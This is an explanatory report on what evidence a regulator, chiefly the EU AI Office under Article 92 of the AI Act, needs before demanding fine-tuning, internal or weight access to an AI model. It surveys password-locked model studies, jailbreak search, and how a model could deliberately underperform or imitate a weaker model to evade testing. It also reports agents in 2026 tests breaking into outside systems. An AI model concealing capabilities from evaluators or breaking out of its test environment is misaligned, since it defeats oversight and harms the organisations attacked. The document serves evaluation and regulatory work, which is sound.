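# When Query Testing Is Not Enough: The Evidence a Regulator Needs to Compel Deeper Access to an AI Model

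## Levels of access to a model and what each can prove

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, such as by breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a pathogen. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and a small number of outside organisations and government institutes run them too. The outsiders mostly work as customers would, sending text to the model through an online interface and reading its replies while the model stays on the company's servers. A regulator who doubts the result may want to retrain the model, examine its internal workings while it runs, or take away a copy. Whether this deeper access is justified depends on what it can establish that prompting cannot.

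### The parts of a model and the work of testing it

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines them as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. Anyone with a copy of the weights effectively has a copy of the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every word while the weights stay fixed. The network's final outputs are the logits, one score for each possible next word or word fragment. Software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next word from them.

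Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. A gradient can also be computed for the input instead of the weights. It then shows which change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a chosen output, which helps both attackers and testers who imitate them.

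Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a proposal for outside scrutiny of large models, describes it as altering a model so that it exhibits new capabilities and tendencies. Developers fine-tune a raw model so that it answers politely and refuses dangerous requests. A tester may fine-tune it to stop refusing, or train it on worked solutions to see whether a skill surfaces. It can be hard to tell whether a capability is new, because fine-tuning that teaches a skill can look from the outside much like fine-tuning that uncovers one the model already had.

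Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of extra effort, through fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing time per answer. The paper acknowledges that elicitation has no clear end, since there is always another way to improve the model's performance.

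Scaffolding is a common way to change a model's test results, sometimes greatly, without changing its weights. It is additional software around the model, such as a calculator it can call or a program that breaks a task into steps and feeds the results back. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of software flaws. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker overwrite a program's memory). A later project, Naptime, put better scaffolding around the same model, which then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

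### Four levels of access

Query access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but nothing else. The tester can run large sets of test problems, search by hand or by program for prompts that get past a refusal, and add scaffolding. It is still query access if the developer switches off the filters that normally screen prompts and answers, or supplies a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The probabilities that the model assigned to its words are best counted as query access too, since they are a fuller form of output.

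Training access lets the tester fine-tune the model on data of their choosing without holding the weights. The tester uploads examples, the developer's machines train a private copy on them, and the tester queries that copy through the usual interface. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that OpenAI already sold such a service for GPT-3.5. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) adds that even simple forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, can be done with fine-tuning access alone, though harder cases may need the expertise of the developer's staff. So a regulator's argument that only fine-tuning would expose a capability supports training access, but does not by itself justify taking possession of the weights.

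With access to internals, the tester can read or alter the model's activations or gradients while it runs. Reading activations lets the tester use probes, small classifiers that look for signs that the model represents a fact or concept it does not mention in its answers. Altering activations lets the tester push the model towards a behaviour directly, without searching for a prompt that produces it. Gradients let the tester automate the search for prompts that make the model fail. The tester can do all of this without a copy of the weights if the developer offers an interface that runs the tester's programs on the developer's machines.

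Weight transfer gives testers a copy of the parameters, so they can do everything above on their own computers. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, a sufficiently flexible remote interface allows everything that full possession does except copying the parameters. The main benefit of a transfer is therefore independence from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems testers face when they depend on a company's interface: severe limits on the number of queries, updates partway through testing that invalidate earlier results, and providers who swap in a weaker version of the model at busy times without notice. Testers with their own copy avoid these problems, but that copy creates another place the weights could leak from.

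### Black box, white box and the shades between

Software testers have long distinguished black-box from white-box testing by whether the tester can see the code. Casper and colleagues applied these terms to AI audits. They divided access chiefly into black-box (inputs and outputs only), white-box (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune) and a new category, outside-the-box, which covers documents and other context, including training data, source code, methods and the findings of internal tests. They also recognized many grey-box levels between black-box and white-box. The closest to white-box is "de facto white-box" access, a remote interface that lets auditors run any process on the model without obtaining its parameters. Google had already argued in 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than access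 to source code.

Black-box audits are limited because the space of possible prompts is too large to cover, so testers rely on their own ideas of what to ask and miss failures they didn't think to look for. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about how the model responds to untested prompts. Searching with gradients finds failures faster than guesswork, including kinds that a human would hardly think to try, such as strings of gibberish that make a model give an answer it had refused. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had tried to train away.

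The paper surveys other people's experiments without adding its own, and its evidence is uneven. White-box attacks dominate research on image recognition, where a program can adjust a pixel by any tiny amount. Text comes in whole words, which makes the gradient much harder to use, and the paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Researchers developed several of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working out a prompt on a freely available model and then sending it to the closed one, which a tester with query access can also do. The survey supports the claim that deeper access adds methods, but it does not measure how often those methods catch a dangerous capability that determined prompting misses.

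Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) turned the distinction into a scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The scale grades the depth of access to the model, the information that comes with it and the time allowed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it, and the scale is an attempt to fill that gap.

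At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators get at least 20 business days of query access before release. They can query helpful-only versions and versions saved earlier in training, see the model's reasoning, and turn filters off. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, control over how the software picks each word, and the probabilities of output words. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, and lets evaluators fine-tune with their own loss function. Charnock and colleagues reserve it for step-changes in capability, or for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. They judge AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. A regulator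 who demands a copy of the weights is asking for more than AL3 provides.

The labels do not travel well from one paper to another. Fine-tuning moves the most:

| Level of access | What the tester can do | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Send prompts, read answers | Black-box | Black-box, with visible reasoning and helpful-only models | Black-box; grey-box with visible reasoning; outside-the-box for helpful-only models |
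| Training | Choose data for fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box; white-box if the tester also designs the loss | Outside-the-box |
| Internals | Read or alter activations or gradients | Grey-box for some activations, white-box (at least de facto) for gradients | Grey-box for some activations, white-box for full access | Grey-box for some activations, white-box for all |
| Weight transfer | Run a copy independently | White-box | Not on the scale | White-box |

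The three papers disagree even though Stephen Casper is an author of all of them. Other papers divide access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an accident, uses grey-box for access to logs, prompts and records of the tools a system used, with no view of the model's internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) treats training-based methods as separate from black-box and white-box ones. Elsewhere in their paper, Brundage and colleagues list sampling, fine-tuning, internals and weights as separate types of access, which is the division that matters most to a regulator. An order that names the operation avoids the ambiguity of an order for "grey-box access", which could require a company to hand over server logs or to let an outsider retrain its model, depending on the definition used.

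### Why a failed prompt proves so little

A model that writes a working exploit for a software flaw has demonstrated that ability, but if it fails, the tester learns only that this prompt and scaffolding did not produce an exploit on this attempt. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. The highest score a tester observes can never exceed the best score the model would get under any testing method. Trying more methods can raise the observed score, but however many fail, the tester cannot learn from those failures how far it is below the best possible score.

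Even with the right method, a tester can miss a capability by chance. If a prompt draws out the capability on 2% of attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 36% chance of seeing only failures (0.98 to the power of 50). A 2% success rate does not much hinder a criminal who can keep trying. This is why *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) holds that large samples are necessary only for estimating average performance, while a few well-supported attempts can find the upper end of what a system can do.

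A model's success on a test needs some checking before it counts. The model may have guessed the answer to a multiple-choice question, or the task may poorly represent the real one, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that skill in a controlled test may not carry over to other settings. A better task or a repeat of the test can address these doubts, and both require only query access. A regulator who can reproduce a model's dangerous behavior therefore already has grounds for alarm and can act without seeing the model's activations.

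Deeper access matters mainly when somebody wants to claim that a model is safe. Developers make that claim in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and one common premise is that the model failed the dangerous-capability tests. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the one-sidedness of such tests "a commonplace" and formalizes it. He describes the examiner and the model by the distinctions each can draw. A model that cannot tell apart two inputs that the examiner can distinguish must answer both the same way, and the examiner will notice. A model that draws every distinction the examiner draws, and more, can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would. No test of behaviour can therefore detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, and a safety case built on behaviour alone has to assume the model's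 cooperation. The theorem shows that a concealing strategy exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether any actual model could carry one out.

Access to a model's internals gives stronger evidence of safety, but still not proof. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability, while Barnett and Thiergart include it among the methods that might always reveal more capability with further effort. They can both be right if the first pair of words, "upper bound", means a better estimate rather than a guarantee. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives two reasons why training a model on demonstrations may not bring out its full capability. The model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating people, or the training might need more examples than the tester has. Probes have a similar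 limit. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. They argue that if no classifier can recover a user's politics from the activations, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of neutral-looking answers. But the search could still have missed something, and Mahran shows that a probe cannot prove absence when it conflates two internal states.

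Evaluators face a lower standard when testing for misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators need only find what human attackers could find, and training access may give them an advantage over attackers who can only send prompts. That advantage disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. If a system might act on its own against its operators' wishes, evaluators must instead find its full ability, and the system may be able to use more of that ability than any tester can draw out.

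### What a demand for deeper access has to establish

The lower-bound argument is sound, and for a regulator it proves too much. It applies to every model ever tested, including harmless ones, and it would apply again after the weights had changed hands. If it were sufficient grounds for compulsion, no company could ever satisfy it. A demand directed at a particular model needs something more specific, and that comes down to four claims:

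1. Queries could have missed a dangerous capability.
2. The capability would matter.
3. The access demanded would reveal it.
4. Nothing less would.

To show that queries could have missed something, a regulator has to name a way this might have happened, such as a refusal that hid the skill, scaffolding that was too weak, or a model that recognised the test. The problem may be easy to fix. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, and giving them more time would solve that.

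Whether a capability matters depends on who can reach it. An ability that appears only after someone alters the weights poses a different hazard in a model that anyone can download than in one behind a guarded interface, where people disagree about whether it is a hazard at all.

A regulator who claims that the access would reveal the capability needs evidence that the method has worked before. The gap between laboratory and practice is widest for this claim, because the white-box successes that Charnock and colleagues cite come from open models.

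A regulator that claims to need a particular level of access must show that the levels below it would not be enough. This claim is easiest to defend for training access, because a prompt cannot change a model's weights. It is hardest to defend for weight transfer, because almost any test that a regulator could run on its own copy could in principle run through an interface on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues, who favour such interfaces, say that building one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once is still an open area of research. A regulator could fairly argue that the interface on offer falls short, but it would have to identify a test that the interface cannot run.

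## What a regulator must state in law before demanding access

A regulator that could support all four claims would have a strong case for deeper access to a model, but the law may let it demand access after showing much less. The European Union is the best worked example. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to AI models under threat of fines, and its rules explicitly mention model weights. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office uses it to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products.

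### Two routes to an evaluation

Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two purposes. It must first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. Under point (a) of the European Commission's *Article 92*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, the office may check whether a provider has met its obligations where "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". Under point (b), it may investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel".

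Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires providers to draw up, such as technical documentation and, for the most capable models, records of how they assessed and reduced risks. The Commission can also request any other information it needs to judge compliance. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the evaluation power as the next step up when the information a provider reports is not enough.

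Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, may send the Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. This is the only point in the process where the Act calls for a reasoned suspicion about a specific model, and the words "in particular" make the alert optional. The AI Office can therefore open an evaluation on the risk route without an alert, and without first finding the provider's information insufficient.

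The risk must also meet the definition of a systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces. It must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Because foreseeable harm is enough, the Commission does not have to wait for an accident.

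The choice of route affects how much access the Commission can justify. Suppose a provider reports that its model failed a set of hacking tests but doesn't explain how it prompted the model. On the compliance route, the AI Office could say that it cannot judge the quality of the testing and ask to rerun the tests. For that it needs roughly the access the provider's own testers had, which may be only prompts and some scaffolding. On the risk route, the question is what the model can do, which failed prompts cannot settle, so fine-tuning and access to internals are much easier to defend.

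### What the Commission has to write down

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to comply. The requirements for an information request under Article 91 are nearly the same, but they don't include "reasons". The difference may be one of emphasis, since Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires reasons for all EU legal acts. Still, the legislators chose to repeat the duty for requests that give the Commission access to the model itself, rather than information about it.

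EU courts expect a regulator to give enough reasons for the company to understand the measure and for a judge to review it, and the detail needed depends on the measure. A demand for access through an ordinary interface might need a few sentences, while a demand for weights should need more, because it has to explain why interface access would not be enough. No court has yet ruled on an Article 92 request, so this is a prediction from general principles.

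The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access, to learn about the company's internal testing, safeguards and procedures, but the provider has no right to one. In practice the Commission seems to prefer talking first. Its explanatory web page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and adds that the AI Office may use its formal powers where those dialogues are not sufficient. Because the page only states policy, a provider that received a demand for weights without prior dialogue could cite it to the Commission, but probably could not have the demand struck down on that ground alone.

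### Weights on the list

Article 92 refers to access through APIs (application programming interfaces, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. Weights appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the detailed rules it adopted on 20 July. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary of the March draft, already lists weights and hosting infrastructure, so both remained after a public consultation.

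Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. The list is open-ended, and the Commission may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more.

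This list matches the levels of access only loosely. An API gives query access. Inspecting and modifying the system state sounds like access to internals, although a provider could read it as covering an AI agent's files and memory but not the model's activations. The list doesn't name fine-tuning, which is arguably the hardest kind of access to replace, so the Commission would have to include it under internal access or the list's open-ended wording. "Access to model weights" could mean that an official reads the weights in a secure room at the company, runs programs on them remotely or takes away a copy, and these place very different burdens on the provider. Because the decision must specify means and conditions, the Commission has to decide which of these it wants.

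Other parts of Article 2 weaken the case for demanding a copy of the weights. The Commission may set minimum standards for speed and query volume, and may require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. Brundage and colleagues complained of low query limits and of models that changed partway through testing. The Commission could forbid most of that in the same decision that orders the interface. If it demands the weights instead, the company can fairly ask what problem with the interface an order could not have fixed.

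### What the wording leaves out

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires a query test. The compliance route opens when information is insufficient, which can happen because a provider answered late, left out a test report or described its methods too briefly. The AI Office could therefore meet the condition without querying the model, and extensive querying that found nothing might bring it no closer to doing so.

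No provision obliges the Commission to try an API first. A provider might argue that the phrase "APIs or *further* appropriate technical means" sets an order of steps, but this argument is weak because "further" can mean "other". A stronger, practical argument applies to models on public sale. The Commission can buy query access to these like any customer, so a provider could ask why it skipped a step that needed no legal power. The Commission would have a reasonable reply if the provider or an outside institute had already done the prompting well and published the results.

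The conditions for evaluating a model include neither a standard of evidence nor a test of necessity. This looks less like an oversight because the drafters included such requirements in neighbouring provisions. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, only on a "prima facie finding" (one that holds at first sight) that the provider has broken the law. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request information for the scientific panel's work only where access to it is "necessary and proportionate".

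The word "appropriate" sets a weaker limit than it seems to. Weights allow every kind of test, so they are appropriate to almost any objective, and a demand for them would nearly always pass if this were the only condition. Two paragraphs later, the text uses a stricter word, requiring providers to give the Commission access to all the elements of the model "which are necessary to achieve the objectives" of the evaluation. This could mean that the Commission gets only what is necessary, or that the provider must not hold back anything the evaluation needs. The sentence appears in a paragraph about the provider's duty to deliver promptly, which favours the second reading.

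The provider has few chances to object before the Commission orders access. It may send reasoned observations about the independence of the experts the Commission appoints. It can reply in writing, within a period of at least 21 days, and see the Commission's file only after the Commission issues preliminary findings, the stage before a fine. The provider therefore has little to go on except the access decision itself. The reasons stated in that decision matter more than they would in a procedure with a hearing, because they may be all the provider can challenge and much of what a judge has to review.

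It is also unclear which models the power covers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing a Euronews report, describes a dispute about the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Specialists doubted that the Act covered tests before release, while a Commission official said it could apply once a model had escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. The same doubt could arise if a regulator demanded the versions evaluators most want, such as a helpful-only model that the company has never sold. The Commission would probably answer that these are variants of a model already on sale, and that employee-level access covers them.

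### What proportionality adds

The implementing regulation's only general reference to proportionality is in Recital 1, an introductory paragraph that explains the law's purpose and has no binding force of its own. According to the recital, the Commission must specify the means of access "to increase legal certainty and ensure proportionality". Once the Commission names the instrument it wants, that instrument can be compared with the alternatives, but the Commission does not have to make the comparison in its decision.

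Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so it binds the Commission whether or not a recital in the regulation repeats it. Under the test the Court of Justice used in *Fedesa* (1990), a measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim requires. Where several suitable measures exist, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the burden must not be out of proportion to the aim. In substance, the requirement to choose the least onerous measure means that the Commission can demand deeper access only if lesser access would not be enough. A provider ordered to hand over its weights could argue before the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, that fine-tuning through its own service would have answered the same question.

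Whether that argument would succeed is hard to predict. EU courts tend to give the Commission room on complex technical judgments and to intervene mainly for manifest errors. Judges would normally defer on a question such as whether a probe of activations would reveal something that scaffolded prompting misses. But a court can defer only to a judgment the Commission has made. If the Commission never considered an interface, that omission would be easier to attack than a bad choice between two options. A careful Commission would therefore compare the levels of access in writing before choosing one, although Article 92 does not require this.

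### Two comparisons: a dawn raid and a Senate bill

Courts have tested something similar in competition law, where the European Commission can inspect a company's premises by surprise to look for evidence of a cartel. This is only an analogy, and no judge has applied it to AI models. Before ordering an inspection, the Commission must already hold "sufficiently serious indicia", meaning concrete signs that give it grounds to suspect an infringement. These signs fall well short of proof. The inspection decision must describe the subject and purpose of the search but need not set out the indicia, though the court can ask to see them if the company challenges the decision.

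In 2017 the Commission ordered inspections at the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché, which ran a joint purchasing alliance. It suspected them of exchanging information about the discounts they obtained from suppliers and about their future commercial strategies. In October 2020 the General Court upheld the inspections for the first suspicion but annulled them for the second, because the Commission had not held sufficiently serious indicia for it. In March 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions altogether, because the evidence came largely from supplier interviews that the Commission had not recorded properly and so could not rely on.

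If the General Court's judgment applied to AI, each suspicion would need its own evidence. Signs that a model hides skill at hacking would not support a search for skill in biology, even if the same fine-tuning run could test both. The Court of Justice's judgment would make record-keeping decisive. If a conversation with a company's former engineer convinced an official that the model was concealing something, the official would need a proper record of the conversation. The Commission would also need to record its prompting. If it has the provider's logs switched off, its own notes of which prompts it tried, with what tools and how often, may be the only evidence that prompting was not enough.

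The analogy with inspections is imperfect. Courts insist on indicia because inspectors enter premises, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects much as it protects a home. A remote interface involves no entry, so the Commission could argue that the standard is too high. Inspections also depend on a suspected breach of the law, whereas the risk route in Article 92 needs none. On the other hand, cartel inspectors arrive unannounced because emails can disappear overnight. A provider's weights will normally still be there after a month of dialogue, so the Commission loses its best reason for skipping lesser steps. A copy of a frontier model's weights may also be worth more than anything inspectors have taken from a supermarket's head office. On balance, the indicia standard seems a fair minimum for weights but excessive for an API.

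The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let a regulator demand access without first showing a reason to doubt the model. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require every developer of an advanced AI system, defined mainly as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to take part. Developers would have to provide, on request, the materials necessary to carry out the programme, which may include code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Because "necessary" refers to the needs of the programme and not to doubts about a particular model, the Department could ask for the weights of a model that nobody suspected of anything. This approach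 has some merit, since a regulator who must show signs of a hidden capability before looking for it may never get to look, and a rule that applies to everyone spares officials from revealing what they suspect. However, the bill uses the size of a training run to decide who must give access, and leaves open what each kind of access can reveal.

### The first requests, and no access decision so far

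Until August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May, OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on Mythos, which the British AI Security Institute had already tested. Once its powers applied, the Commission first used Article 91.

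Accounts differ on the date of the first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and who is therefore well placed to know, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits the other reports better. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports Virkkunen made on the weekend of Saturday 29 August.

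Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of them seem to have concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission sent a separate set to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom it did not name. According to Euractiv, these developers had to explain how they protect their models against theft, how they monitor them after release, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The question about evaluators bears directly on Article 92, because a company that cannot show what its outside testers were allowed to do has supplied information that is close to insufficient.

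Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and it is unclear how much force that gives them. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request receives another one and risks a fine only after that. According to the Mondaq commentary, ignoring a request is itself punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. On either view, the Commission had not yet reached the stage of accessing a model.

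DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the Commission had received replies from all the companies and was analysing them. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which models caused them, which affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her complaint that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A lawyer drafting an Article 92 decision on the compliance route could start from that complaint. Virkkunen responded with more questions, though she added that investigations were possible.

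No access decision under Article 92 had become public by the end of November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes the Commission as still gathering information. The newsletter also reports an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, urging EU leaders to make sure the information requests are followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission could have made a decision without outsiders knowing, since it did not even name the companies it wrote to in August. But a group that follows enforcement closely would have little reason to press for a first evaluation if it had heard of one.

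Limited capacity may be part of the explanation. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office* reports that 40 officials work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. The people with the most practice in testing frontier models have often worked under such contracts. A demand for weights is hard to justify as appropriate to an evaluation's objectives if nobody independent is ready to carry out the evaluation.

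The AI Office is still collecting views on what outsiders should be able to access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like that of its staff. The questions include what access would be appropriate for a given assessment, how evaluators could widen the scope partway through, and how to resolve any resulting disputes with the provider.

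## Capabilities that prompts miss and fine-tuning reveals

Before asking to fine-tune a model, an outside evaluator needs some reason to think that fine-tuning finds abilities that prompts miss. Tests on a commercial model cannot settle this, because nobody knows its full abilities or can tell how much a tester has overlooked. Researchers therefore use planted-capability models, in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. The method comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues.

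### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Their example is translating French words into English, where asking the model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. If a working prompt exists but a tester doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that tester, though it may be obvious to the developer.

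A capability can be hidden by accident. The study cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who wrote that way would have underestimated those models. A capability can also be hidden on purpose, which the study compares to Volkswagen concealing its cars' high emissions.

Their definition of possessing a capability excludes abilities that appear only after someone changes the model's weights. In the experiments below, a working prompt always exists, so an ordinary user could in principle find it by chance.

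### How a password-locked model works

A password-locked model performs well when its prompt contains a particular phrase and badly otherwise. For the coding version, the researchers made a strong model by fine-tuning a copy of DeepSeek-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion weights, on solutions by GPT-4 to make it as good as they could. They made a weak model by training the much smaller Pythia-1B to copy the strong model's answers, so that it would at least attempt the problems.

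They then trained the original DeepSeek model on a mixture of answers from the strong and weak models. When the password appeared before and after a problem, the training answer came from the strong model. When it was missing, the answer came from the weak one. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers inserted a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish. This taught the model to respond to the correct password and not to any odd text around the question.

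The result gives a tester two known scores. The score with the password is the ceiling, and the score without it is what a tester who lacks the password sees. An elicitation method that never uses the password can then be graded by how much of the gap it closes:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model solves 10% of problems when locked and 60% with the password, a method that brings it to 50% has recovered four fifths of the hidden performance.

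The study covered four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining why code is wrong, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The researchers used separate problems to lock, unlock and score the model, so a good score could not come from memorised answers.

### What fine-tuning recovered

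On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers' explanation is that a whole program or proof gives the model much more information about the desired output than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise.

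Unlocking also spread beyond the problems in the training set. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as algebra, and tested them on the others. In mathematics, the models recovered as much performance as they did with demonstrations from every area. Unlocking spread less evenly across subjects in the multiple-choice test. It still spread when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. When the team locked one model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one could unlock the other.

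For tasks where a tester can recognise a correct answer but cannot write one, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In each of the 50 rounds of their simplest version, the model wrote 640 answers, a program kept the best 64, and the model trained on those. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

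### Where it fell short

How much capability fine-tuning reveals depends on the quality of the demonstrations. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model for these tasks, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but well below their full ability, and adding more demonstrations did not help. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company looked for weapons-related and hacking skills by fine-tuning on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem is most serious for models more skilled than any available demonstrator, and those models also worry regulators most.

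On code criticism, even good demonstrations never brought the models to their full performance, probably because the strong version had learned through rewards to outperform the reference answers that the testers used as demonstrations.

The lock may also be unrealistic, because a password is a simple switch that the researchers add late in training, and a real model might hide an ability in a more complicated way. To check, the team trained very small models to be locked from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own.

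A more important limit for a regulator is that Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build locks that would resist clever prompting, and they say their models are a poor test of such prompting. Their results show that fine-tuning can uncover a hidden ability, but give much less support to the claim that nothing short of fine-tuning would.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

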